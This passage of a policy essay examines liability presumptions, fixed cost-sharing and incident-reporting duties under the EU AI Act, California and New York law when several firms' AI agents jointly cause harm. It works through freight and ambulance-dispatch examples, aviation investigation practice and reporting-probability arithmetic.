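| A missing log counts against the deployer | €3,000 | €10,000 |

With the presumption, a deployer saves €7,000 by keeping a log that would otherwise cost it €3,000 a year. The presumption most affects deployers who expect their logs to clear them. A deployer that is certain its agent will be the cause pays €10,000 with or without a log, so it has no reason to store one.

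The Product Liability Directive achieves only part of this, because a court can order a defendant to disclose only the evidence it has. A company that routinely deletes its traces after 30 days, or never records them, has nothing to withhold. The claimant might argue that the company broke the EU AI Act's logging duties and that the court should therefore presume a defect. But those duties would have to count as safety rules meant to prevent the damage, which is debatable because a log is mostly useful after the damage has happened. A presumption meant to ensure that logs exist has to cover records a company should have kept as well as those it hides.

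Such a rule can be unfair to a firm that lost its records in a fire, or that deleted them because data protection law required it. It can also let the firm that caused the loss escape liability if its own log is complete but uninformative. Courts could reduce these problems by presuming no more than the surviving evidence allows. In the load example with C's log missing, C's principal would then pay a third of the loss, the top of its range, instead of all of it.

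### Fixing responsibility in advance

Legislators or contracting parties can avoid the causal dispute by deciding beforehand who pays. Srinivasan, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, considers systems in which one agent takes a user's request and hands parts of it to other companies' agents. One option she offers lawmakers is a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible. She points out that existing law leaves this open. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not specify which of the companies involved should pay.

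The freight outage had no coordinating agent, so the natural candidate for liability is the freight service, which could have refused requests. Alternatively, its contracts could divide the cost of any outage among the customers in proportion to their limits, which would make each responsible for a third. Such a clause binds only those who signed it, so a shipper who has no contract with any of them could still sue whomever the law allows.

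The main advantage of the arrangement is that it works without a finding of what caused the incident. Victims get their money sooner, nobody has to pay for a hundred re-runs, and each party can predict its liability well enough to insure against it. If the service requires a deposit from every customer before admitting that customer's agents, even a deployer who can't be traced will have paid part of its share. When many agents contributed to the harm, little is lost by not searching for a decisive one.

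The same arrangement can burden a party that could not have prevented the harm. As Srinivasan notes, a deployer may not know which other agents its agent called on. The developer of a coordinating agent could end up paying for the faults of an agent it never chose and cannot inspect.

Fixed shares also weaken the incentive to make agents safer. Suppose the retailer could prevent a €1 million outage by spending €500,000 on a better agent. If it pays a third of any loss, preventing the outage saves it only €333,333, so it will not buy the agent, although the three firms together would be €500,000 better off. Firms that already know who will pay also have less reason to find out what happened, so the same agents may cause the next outage.

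A rule that fixes only who pays first can keep some of that incentive. The Compensation Act and the Product Liability Directive both let the party that has paid the victim recover money from others who are liable. That party then has a reason to investigate, but only if it is likely to recover more than the investigation costs. Contracts can also reward disclosure directly. The freight service could charge a third of the loss to each customer that hands over its logs within a week, and a larger share to any that does not.

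## What incident reporting rules ask for

Reporting rules require an account of an incident within days, whereas courts may take years to decide who pays for it. The companies that must report may have seen only their own part of the incident. Most of these rules are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

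### Six schemes compared

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the very largest models. The other two schemes are voluntary. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that anyone can submit a case to.

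| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Causal question | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Did the system lead to the harm, directly or indirectly? | Only in a footnote to the draft guidance |
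| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | What were the chain of events and the root cause? | Can appear in the chain of events |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Why does the event qualify? | No field in the law |
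| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| OECD framework | Anyone, voluntarily | AI incident | None | Did AI lead to the harm, directly or indirectly? | Definition covers "one or more AI systems" |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | Alleged harm or near-harm that implicates an AI system | None | Who allegedly developed and deployed the system? | One entry can name several companies |

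The American laws require the least information about causes. A report under California's SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that "materially contributes" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When several agents act together, contribution is easier to show than but-for causation. But "a single incident" excludes harm that builds up over many small ones, and the duty to report falls on whoever trained the model, so a firm that builds a freight agent on somebody else's model does not have to report. California also lets members of the public submit reports, which could help because the victim or the operator of a shared environment often sees more than any developer.

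Article 55 leaves the most room to report an incident with complicated causes. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they report the chain of events that led directly or indirectly to the incident, along with a root-cause analysis. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template makes the first report due within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Providers therefore have time to add other companies' findings, but they can't compel those companies to share them.

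The Hugging Face attack fell under this second duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

### When a provider has to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at most. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

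The 15-day outer deadline is only a limited safeguard against providers that never work out the cause, because causation is part of the definition of a serious incident. The definition covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A provider that knows someone was hurt, but has no reason to connect this with its system, is arguably not aware of a serious incident, so the 15 days would never start.

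The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* repeats "becomes aware" without defining it. A regulator could take the phrase to mean awareness of the harm alone. Every provider with a system near an accident would then have to report, and the authorities would receive many reports about systems that played no part in one.

Suppose three districts use AI agents from different providers to dispatch ambulances, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk. All three agents can draw on a shared reserve of 12 ambulances, and each may take up to eight. One night each agent takes four. A dispatcher in a fourth district, who works without AI, finds the reserve empty, and a patient who waits too long suffers permanent brain damage. If any one of the agents had not been used, four ambulances would have been free, so the outcome depended on each agent.

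Provider A's log shows four permitted reservations and a prompt response to every call in its own district. It doesn't record the injury or the empty reserve. Even if A learns of both from a newspaper, it cannot tell from its log whether the reserve would have been empty without its reservations. A's four emptied the reserve if the other two agents together asked for between 8 and 11 ambulances, but if they asked for 12 or more, it would have been empty anyway. B and C are in the same position. All three providers could say in good faith that they had established neither a link nor a reasonable likelihood of one, and the authority might receive no report.

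The people who could connect the events have no duty to report them. Whoever runs the reserve knows how many ambulances each agent took, but is neither a provider nor a deployer. The fourth district saw the injury but deploys no AI. The other three districts are deployers, but they saw nothing unusual. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission's draft takes to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

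Nugteren notes that Article 72 also requires providers to analyse how a high-risk system interacts with other AI systems. That might lead A to ask how often the reserve runs low. She adds that providers have no mechanism for sharing what they find, so A would depend on the goodwill of B, C and the reserve's operator.

The order of the duties makes things worse, because the protections for evidence, though sensible, begin only after someone has decided that there is something to report. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate "following the reporting" of a serious incident. During that investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. Before anyone decides there is something to report, only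 the general logging rules protect the evidence, and they don't cover the reserve's records.

### How far indirect causation helps

The draft guidance uses a version of the but-for test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Causation can also be indirect. In one example, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

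Every example in the draft has one AI system followed by a person or an organisation, but the same reasoning applies when another AI agent comes next. If agent A reports an available ambulance that does not exist, and agent B relies on the report and sends nobody else, A's error is an indirect cause of the delay even though B acted last. The draft therefore already covers faulty outputs that pass through other agents, which are a large part of the multi-agent problem.

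The but-for test works less well with redundant causes. If each dispatch agent had asked for seven ambulances, any two of them would have emptied the reserve, so none would be a but-for cause. The words "in its concrete form" help only if removing one agent would have shortened the wait and made the injury less severe.

More basically, the test applies to an incident or a malfunction, and the agents may have produced neither. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented. An agent that takes four ambulances when it is allowed up to eight has done what its provider said it would, so the provider can end its assessment without considering causes. The draft does list "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. A regulator could stretch this to cover behaviour that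 is unexpected only in combination with that of other agents, though a provider's lawyer would probably dispute that reading.

The draft also treats a system as the cause only when people use it as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to unexpected errors by "system-users". It is unclear whether another company's agent can be a system-user. If it can, A could argue that B's agent unforeseeably misread a perfectly good message, and that A therefore has nothing to report. B would still have to report its own agent's error, if B could see it.

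### One system and one event

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make the best-known criticism of the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argue that the draft assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a one-to-one relation between cause and incident. They want it to recognise explicitly that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and that harm can accumulate over many occurrences. Two of them work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact.

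The text mostly supports them on the first point. It refers throughout to "an AI system" or "the AI system concerned", and none of its examples involves two systems. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. One part of the definition requires the same operator to have committed the breach in at least three member states. Three companies whose agents jointly caused the same harm would not fit that part, although they might fit another.

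But the causal test identifies all three agents in the original ambulance case, so the one-to-one relation is not part of that test. Each provider would have to report if its agent had deviated from its expected performance and the provider knew about the other agents. The draft mishandles redundant causes and normal behaviour, which are narrower problems and easier to fix.

A footnote to the Commission's draft quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" and the use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems". The draft says that reporting under the Act should follow the OECD framework wherever possible. Moving the OECD wording into the main text would answer much of the criticism about single systems and single events, though the Act's own definition would still refer to one system.

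Some of the critics' examples would remain outside Article 73 whatever the guidance said. Setting petrol prices and trading shares are not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so Article 73 would not have required a report on the German petrol stations or the Flash Crash. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. Claude is a general-purpose model, and the draft guidance expressly leaves serious incidents with such models to Article 55.

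They are right that the draft has no channel for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report an incident. The AI Act lets people complain to the authorities about infringements, but the ambulance case may not involve one. Nugteren recommends that the AI Office accept substantiated notifications from outsiders, who can see patterns across providers that no single log would reveal. This seems the most useful of the proposed changes, because a notification from the fourth district would give all three providers a reason to investigate.

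### Reports that go to different authorities

When providers do report, their reports may go to different bodies. Nugteren describes a vertical split, in which model providers report to the AI Office while providers of high-risk systems report to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. Reporting is also split horizontally, because each provider reports only what its own logs contain.

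The European Union's Digital Omnibus has narrowed the vertical split. If the same company or group developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, its reports now go to the AI Office. Exceptions include systems connected to regulated products and those used in critical infrastructure. The split remains where one company supplies the model and another builds the system.

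Suppose provider A, based in Ireland, developed the model that all three ambulance agents run on, and the injury happened in Spain. A would report its agent to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the Irish authority. A might also have to report as the model's provider under Article 55. Providers B and C would report their agents to the Spanish authority, which is closest to the incident but would have reports on only two of the three agents.

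Article 73 obliges national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so all three reports should reach the same institution. Nugteren's conclusion that no single authority receives a complete picture is therefore slightly too strong as a claim about who hears of the incident. However, nobody has to recognise that the reports describe the same night, and a notification need not contain the logs that would show it. The draft's paragraph on the Commission's role contains only a note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System".

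The horizontal split is harder to repair because combining three partial accounts requires someone with the power to request the missing information. Nugteren proposes guidance on when providers should investigate together, what they should at least share, and how the AI Office should coordinate cross-border cases. She would test disclosure arrangements in voluntary pilots before making any of this a standard.

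Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 move some multi-agent cases towards a single report. According to Nugteren, the guidelines treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one AI system, including the linked actions of agents. One company's team of ten dispatch agents would then count as a single system with a single provider. Nugteren notes that this does not cover agents under separate control that merely affect one another.

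Other laws divide the reports further. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties elsewhere, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. In the Commission's reading, this applies to systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic, and to certain financial systems. An outage in one of these systems would be reported to cybersecurity or financial authorities instead. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. But NIS2 covers networks and services, and the draft doesn't link a NIS2 report to an AI provider's account of the same event. Automated systems from different firms are especially likely to affect one another in two of these areas, power grids and financial markets.

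### Where the law stands in late 2026

The Act required the Commission to issue its Article 73 guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission instead announced a consultation on a draft, which ran until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), and Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote that the guidelines would be legally binding from that month.

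The guidance on Article 73 of the EU AI Act is probably still a draft as of December 2026. No final version seems to have appeared, although the latest evidence is from the autumn. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, an overview by Latvia's central bank that takes account of the July 2026 amendments, still lists it as a draft. The duty to report comes from Article 73 itself, and the guidance would not be binding even if adopted. The Act describes it as guidance to facilitate compliance, and the Commission's transparency guidelines, published in July 2026, are non-binding according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*.

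That duty probably does not apply yet. The Omnibus postpones the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not postponed by name, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka accordingly gives the reporting duty the same dates as the logging duties, December 2027 and August 2028.

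Because older systems are exempt, an authority could receive a report about only one of several agents involved in an incident. If B's and C's dispatch agents are in use before December 2027 and A's arrives a month later, only A will have to report at first. A private company's agent could stay exempt for years. A's agent would then look responsible simply because only A had a duty to report.

Article 55 and the other duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By the end of that month, it had sent its first formal requests for information, some about how providers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until December 2027, an incident between agents will reach the authorities under the AI Act only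 if a provider of one of the most capable models links it to that model. Even after that date, the freight outage would trigger none of the four compulsory duties in the table, because it injured nobody and ended after two hours.

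## Reporting an incident with records missing

No law would require anyone to report the freight outage, but somebody may still want to. The freight service may need its customers' logs before they disappear, or the wholesaler may suspect that other firms have had the same problem. Whoever reports it will have seen only part of the incident, so the report should mainly help other people find the rest.

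### From the first hour to the first report

The reporter should preserve records first, because logs may expire while the rest of the work is being done. The reporter should stop automatic deletion, copy the logs and the state of the system before anyone restarts or updates it, and give a fingerprint of the copy to an outside party. The next step is to ask everyone else who may hold records to do the same. The request should specify a service and a period, such as all traffic to the freight service between 8.30 and 11.30, rather than a theory of what happened. A firm asked only for "slot releases" could comply fully and still delete its records of searches. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping outside material, such as user complaints and news coverage, which can help to date the harm.

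The next step is to describe the harm without naming a culprit. In the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the description covers only observable behaviour, and suspected causes go in a separate field. For example, a reporter would write "the service received 400 requests a minute with the retailer's access key" rather than "the retailer's agent flooded the service". If the first report blames the retailer, investigators will probably ask the retailer for its logs and leave the other firms alone. Those firms' logs may expire within a month, and the first guess will then look well supported because no records remain that could contradict it.

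Times need the same care. The European Commission's template has fields for when an incident started, was detected and ended, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template does not define these times. The end could be when the system was working again or when the harm stopped. The freight service recovered after two hours, but goods that had missed their ships arrived days late, so its report should give both end times.

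The reporter then lists each participant as known, suspected or possible. A participant is known if a record places its agent or account in the shared environment at the time of the incident, and suspected if there is only indirect evidence that it was there. A possible participant had access to the environment, but nothing shows whether it used that access. None of these labels implies that the participant caused any part of the incident.

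The proposed template only partly suits this step. A reporter can repeat its fields for every system that may have contributed, and can describe how the systems interacted. But one field records whether each system was the "main contributing system", which a reporter with only one log can rarely know. The model's name and version are marked with an asterisk, apparently because they are compulsory, but a freight service that sees only access keys could supply neither. Reporters need to be able to answer "unknown" in all these fields.

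Every statement in the report also needs a label. "Observed" means somebody has a record of the event, and the report names whose record it is. "Inferred" means the reporter worked it out, and the report gives the reasoning. "Unknown" is more informative than an empty field, which could mean nobody looked. For dates and quantities, the template uses the labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown".

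For each missing record, the reporter states who may hold it and when it is likely to expire, then sends updates as evidence arrives. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the receiving body assign the first report a number and that the reporter quote it in every later one. Earlier versions should stay readable, so that anyone who relied on an entry can see that it has changed.

### A sample report

In this variation on the freight outage, the third access key belongs to a logistics company that runs agents for twelve clients. The freight service also has a public search page that works without a key. The service sends the following initial report on the afternoon of the outage, 3 March.

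| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nobody could book lorry space from 9.14 to 11.14. | Observed (our logs) |
| Further harm | At least 14 shipments missed their ships. | Observed (customers' calls); full number unknown |
| Earlier event | A carrier withdrew a route at 9.06. | Observed (our logs); any connection unknown |
| Traffic in the last full minute | Each of three access keys sent 400 requests, and the public page sent 30. Our capacity is 1,000. | Observed (our logs) |
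| Known participants | The retailer, the wholesaler and a logistics company hold the three keys. | Observed (our contracts); number of agents unknown |
| Suspected participant | The manufacturer is a client of the logistics company. Most of the rejected requests in our error log with that company's key were for the manufacturer's usual routes. | Inferred |
| Possible participants | The logistics company has eleven other clients. Anyone can use the public page. | Unknown |
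| Reactions between agents | Before the outage, we kept only totals per minute. | Unknown |

| Missing record | Who may hold it | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents used the third key, and for whom | Logistics company | 2 April |
| Traces of all the agents | Retailer, wholesaler, logistics company | Unknown |
| Earlier versions of the list of free slots | Our hosting company, in its backups | 10 March |

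We have copied our own logs and asked all four companies to keep their records from 8.30 to 11.30. We do not know whether any agent malfunctioned. We will update this report by 10 March.

Six days later, the logistics company replies that it had 26 agents running for five clients, including the manufacturer. The update moves those five clients to the list of known participants and cites the logistics company as the source. The company also says the other seven clients were absent, but nobody has checked this.

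Even with the first version, investigators need not trace the people who sent the 30 requests from the public page, because those requests could not have pushed any combination of the three keys past 1,000 in that minute.

### What a receiving body can add

A regulator, an industry association or any other body that collects reports can compare them by time, target and harm. Time alone is a weak guide. Suppose the body receives 20 other reports on the day of the outage, spread evenly over 24 hours, and treats any report within ten minutes of the outage as a possible match. The expected number of accidental matches is

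20 × 20 / 1,440 ≈ 0.28

so there is about a one in four chance of at least one. Requiring both reports to name the same service would remove nearly all of these accidents, but it would also lose some real matches. The wholesaler might report only that its booking agent had stopped working.

Linking reports is therefore safer than merging them, because a link is easy to undo. Linking also lets analysts count the reports as one incident or several, a question that Sidhu and colleagues leave open for recurring failures and for harm from one model in many separate deployments.

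Rare strings are better than timestamps for matching records. For example, leaked credentials connected OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. A body that receives incident reports could routinely compare fingerprints of such strings, so that nobody has to send it a working password.

The receiving body can also ask other operators to search and preserve their logs. If the freight service asks the logistics company directly, the company may suspect it of trying to shift the blame, but the receiving body can ask without revealing who reported the incident. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree to share signals across deployments, so that each can use patterns the others have seen even when their agents don't share an identity system. Such an agreement would cover only the organisations that joined it.

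Some patterns are visible only across incidents. One outage after a withdrawn route could be bad luck. If five services failed after sudden shortages, and all five had promised customers more capacity than they had, the body could test whether overpromising contributed to the failures. It could then bring the companies into a joint investigation.

### How aviation investigators use rivals' evidence

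The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has run joint investigations for decades. It has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, 2,000 of them in aviation, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It therefore invites organisations with relevant expertise to take part as "parties". These typically include the airline and the manufacturers of the aircraft and engine, according to NTSB guidance (2024). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is a party by law.

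Parties work under the NTSB's direction and may contribute only people with technical knowledge. The NTSB excludes anyone who holds a legal position, is pursuing litigation, or represents claimants or insurers. Party status is a privilege that confers no rights. Participants sign an NTSB form acknowledging that they may not withhold any relevant information and can lose their status for conduct that harms the investigation. A party that submits legally privileged material must say so at the time. The NTSB then reviews whether the material is relevant and whether the public needs to see it, under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Parties to the investigation*.

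The system also separates the facts from the conclusions. Investigators write factual reports, the parties check them for accuracy, and the NTSB publishes them. An engine maker and an airline have opposite interests in many accidents, so each has a reason to catch errors that favour the other. The NTSB alone then analyses the facts, determines the probable cause and writes the final report. Parties can propose findings, which the NTSB also publishes.

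US law bars litigants from using the Board's final accident report in a civil suit for damages. This lets the Board look for causes without deciding who pays. Litigants can still use the factual reports, however, so evidence that a party provides may help someone sue it. The arrangement also lets the companies take part in the investigation but excludes those who represent the injured, which is a weakness if all the companies would benefit from the investigation missing something.

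A joint investigation of the freight outage could copy these rules, with engineers from the four firms checking a common factual account, but it would lack several things that make the rules effective in aviation. Owners have to register their aircraft, and airliners must carry flight recorders, so investigators usually start with a list of participants and a record of events. The NTSB can also legally compel companies to produce evidence. In a voluntary investigation, nobody could compel the logistics company to name its clients, and excluding it for withholding information would not punish it if it preferred to stay silent.

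### When operators stay silent

None of this starts until somebody reports. Suppose three operators each have a 0.3 probability of reporting an incident and decide independently. The probability that at least one reports is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or 66 per cent. All three report only 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time, or about 3 per cent. To match reports, the receiving body needs at least two, which it gets 22 per cent of the time.

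The operators may not decide independently whether to report. They may share a fear of liability, get the same legal advice or rely on the same monitoring software. In the freight outage, each firm had a log that looked normal. The next table shows the effect of such shared influences. In every row, each operator still reports 30 per cent of incidents overall. In the middle row, all three stay silent in half of all incidents, and each reports with probability 0.6 in the other half.

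| How the operators decide | At least one report | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| Silent together in half of all incidents | 47% | 32% | 11% |
| Always alike | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When operators' decisions about whether to report are correlated, more incidents go entirely unreported, but those that are reported have more reports on average. This can lead a receiving body to overestimate its coverage. It might estimate how often operators report by checking how often B reported an incident that A had reported. With independent decisions, this gives 30 per cent, which is correct. In the middle row it gives 60 per cent, twice the true figure, and in the last row it gives 100 per cent.

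Aviation has a separate scheme to encourage reporting, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report near misses and mistakes confidentially. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not use the reports for enforcement, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

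Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. The aviation scheme would be hard to copy, partly because it encourages reporting by waiving penalties. That matters to pilots, who can lose their licences, but a firm needs no licence to let an agent book lorry space. Pilots also usually notice a near miss. If the freight service had reached 990 requests a minute without failing, no customer would have seen anything unusual in its own log, and only the service could have reported how close it came to failure.

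Confidentiality also conflicts with attribution. Removing a firm's name from a report does little to hide the firm if it is one of a service's three large customers, and removing enough detail to hide it would also remove the information needed to match its report with others. Confidential reports therefore seem better suited to finding hazards than to establishing which agents caused a particular incident. A body that wants to use them for both would have to keep the firms' identities itself and convince those reporting that no regulator or court could obtain them.

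### Reports from users, researchers and whistleblowers

An outsider, such as a user, helps most when the operators tend to stay silent together. If a user also reports with probability 0.3, independently of the operators, the chance of at least one report rises from 66 to 76 per cent when the operators decide independently of each other, and from 30 to 51 per cent when they always make the same decision.

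Outsiders may also see things that no operator can. Nugteren mentions similar behaviour across several providers' systems, effects that build up on particular groups of people, and changes to a whole market. A researcher who collects prices from every shop in a town could notice that they rise together, while each shop's log shows only that shop reacting sensibly to its competitors. Users can sometimes help an operator find the right record. According to Ezell and colleagues, people who reported a problem to OpenAI could include their conversation's identifier, which let the company find the matching logs. A person harmed by somebody else's agent does not have this identifier.

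A whistleblower may know that a log exists, or that someone has deleted it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues consider confidential channels essential for incidents involving several agents, because it is hard to hold any single provider accountable. They offer no evidence on how reliable such reports would be. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described reporting channels, and four described ways for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle, though companies may do more internally than they publish.

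If anyone can report an incident, some reports will be false, either by mistake or because somebody invented a log, and AI makes long, plausible reports easy to produce. The receiving body can ask for a detail that it can check against another party's records, such as a request number or the exact wording of an error message. It should also ask how each reporter knows what they are reporting, so that it can judge what duplicate reports add. Reports from five hundred customers who each saw the freight service fail are good evidence of how far the harm spread, but reports from ten people who read the same article add nothing to the article.

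A firm may report an incident for its own advantage even when everything in the report is true. The retailer could rush to report the wholesaler's 400 requests a minute and leave out its own. A competitor could repeatedly report an agent to make its operator look dangerous. The best protection is to require more evidence for more serious steps. A single plausible report should be enough to request that a firm keep three hours of logs, which costs almost nothing. Making the firm search those logs should require more evidence, and naming it in public should require independent evidence from someone who did not gain from the accusation. A self-interested reporter could then make a firm store some extra logs, but could not easily get an accusation accepted as the official account.

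### What a database of news reports can show

Outsiders supply nearly all the evidence in the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 reports associated with them. Most of the reports came from news and trade media, almost exclusively in English. The database's founders modelled it on aviation's records, but journalists rarely get the technical detail that accident investigators collect.

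Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5 per cent of incidents, and neither was known in 9.4 per cent. About 80 per cent of the incidents where neither was known involved deepfakes. The entries record who allegedly built or used the system, which does not establish what caused the harm.

The database's editors also hoped that companies would explain what went wrong. They had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 fits its percentages.) Even these five lacked the technical detail needed to learn from the failures. Other companies pointed to someone else when questioned. When journalists asked about apparently fake authors in *Sports Illustrated*, the magazine's publisher said that another company had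 supplied the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of an inaccurate sepsis warning system said that its customers could adjust the model. An incident report can count it as observed that a company made such a statement, though whether the statement is true may remain unknown.

Incidents with a known company to blame were not more likely to get a response. Incidents where the developer was also the deployer made up 45 per cent of the database but 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses. For incidents with neither known, the figures were 9.4 and 29 per cent, mainly because the editors had also tagged reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators. Richards and colleagues argue convincingly that the database is useful for studying how society reacts to harm and which people manage to get an answer. It is much less useful for determining who was responsible.

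More coverage of an incident does not replace lost evidence. Pupils at a New Jersey school allegedly shared fake nude images of classmates, and the database contains 21 tagged responses to the incident, including accounts of a police investigation and of proposed laws. But the police had recovered no images, which made their source difficult to trace. Similarly, if nobody had recorded the successive versions of the list of free slots, a hundred accurate accounts of the freight outage could not recreate them.

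### Why counts are not rates

How often a system appears in a collection of incident reports can depend on how much it is used and who submits the reports, as well as how dangerous it is. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in one group of incidents, but judging how dangerous the cars are requires knowing the distance they travelled. They also found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and warn that this number may reflect the interests of the few editors who submitted many of the reports. One frequent contributor told them that he or she stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

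For AI agents, the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = agents running × incidents per agent × probability that someone reports an incident

Comparing how often different models' agents have incidents requires deployment data and an estimate of the reporting probability, as well as the number of reports. Suppose a database has 30 reports about agents built on model X and 10 about agents built on model Y. X looks worse by number of reports. If 60,000 agents ran on X and 5,000 on Y, there were 0.5 reports per 1,000 agents for X and 2 for Y, so Y looks worse by that measure. But if people reported 10 per cent of X's incidents and 40 per cent of Y's, each model had 5 incidents per 1,000 agents.

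Even a correct incident rate per agent can mislead when agents interact. Ten agents on a shared service form 45 pairs, and 20 agents form 190. If every pair is equally likely to cause an incident, doubling the number of agents more than quadruples the incidents and more than doubles the rate per agent, although no agent has become worse. To tell whether a high rate comes from a bad agent or a crowded service, an analyst needs to know which agents were running on the same service at the same time.
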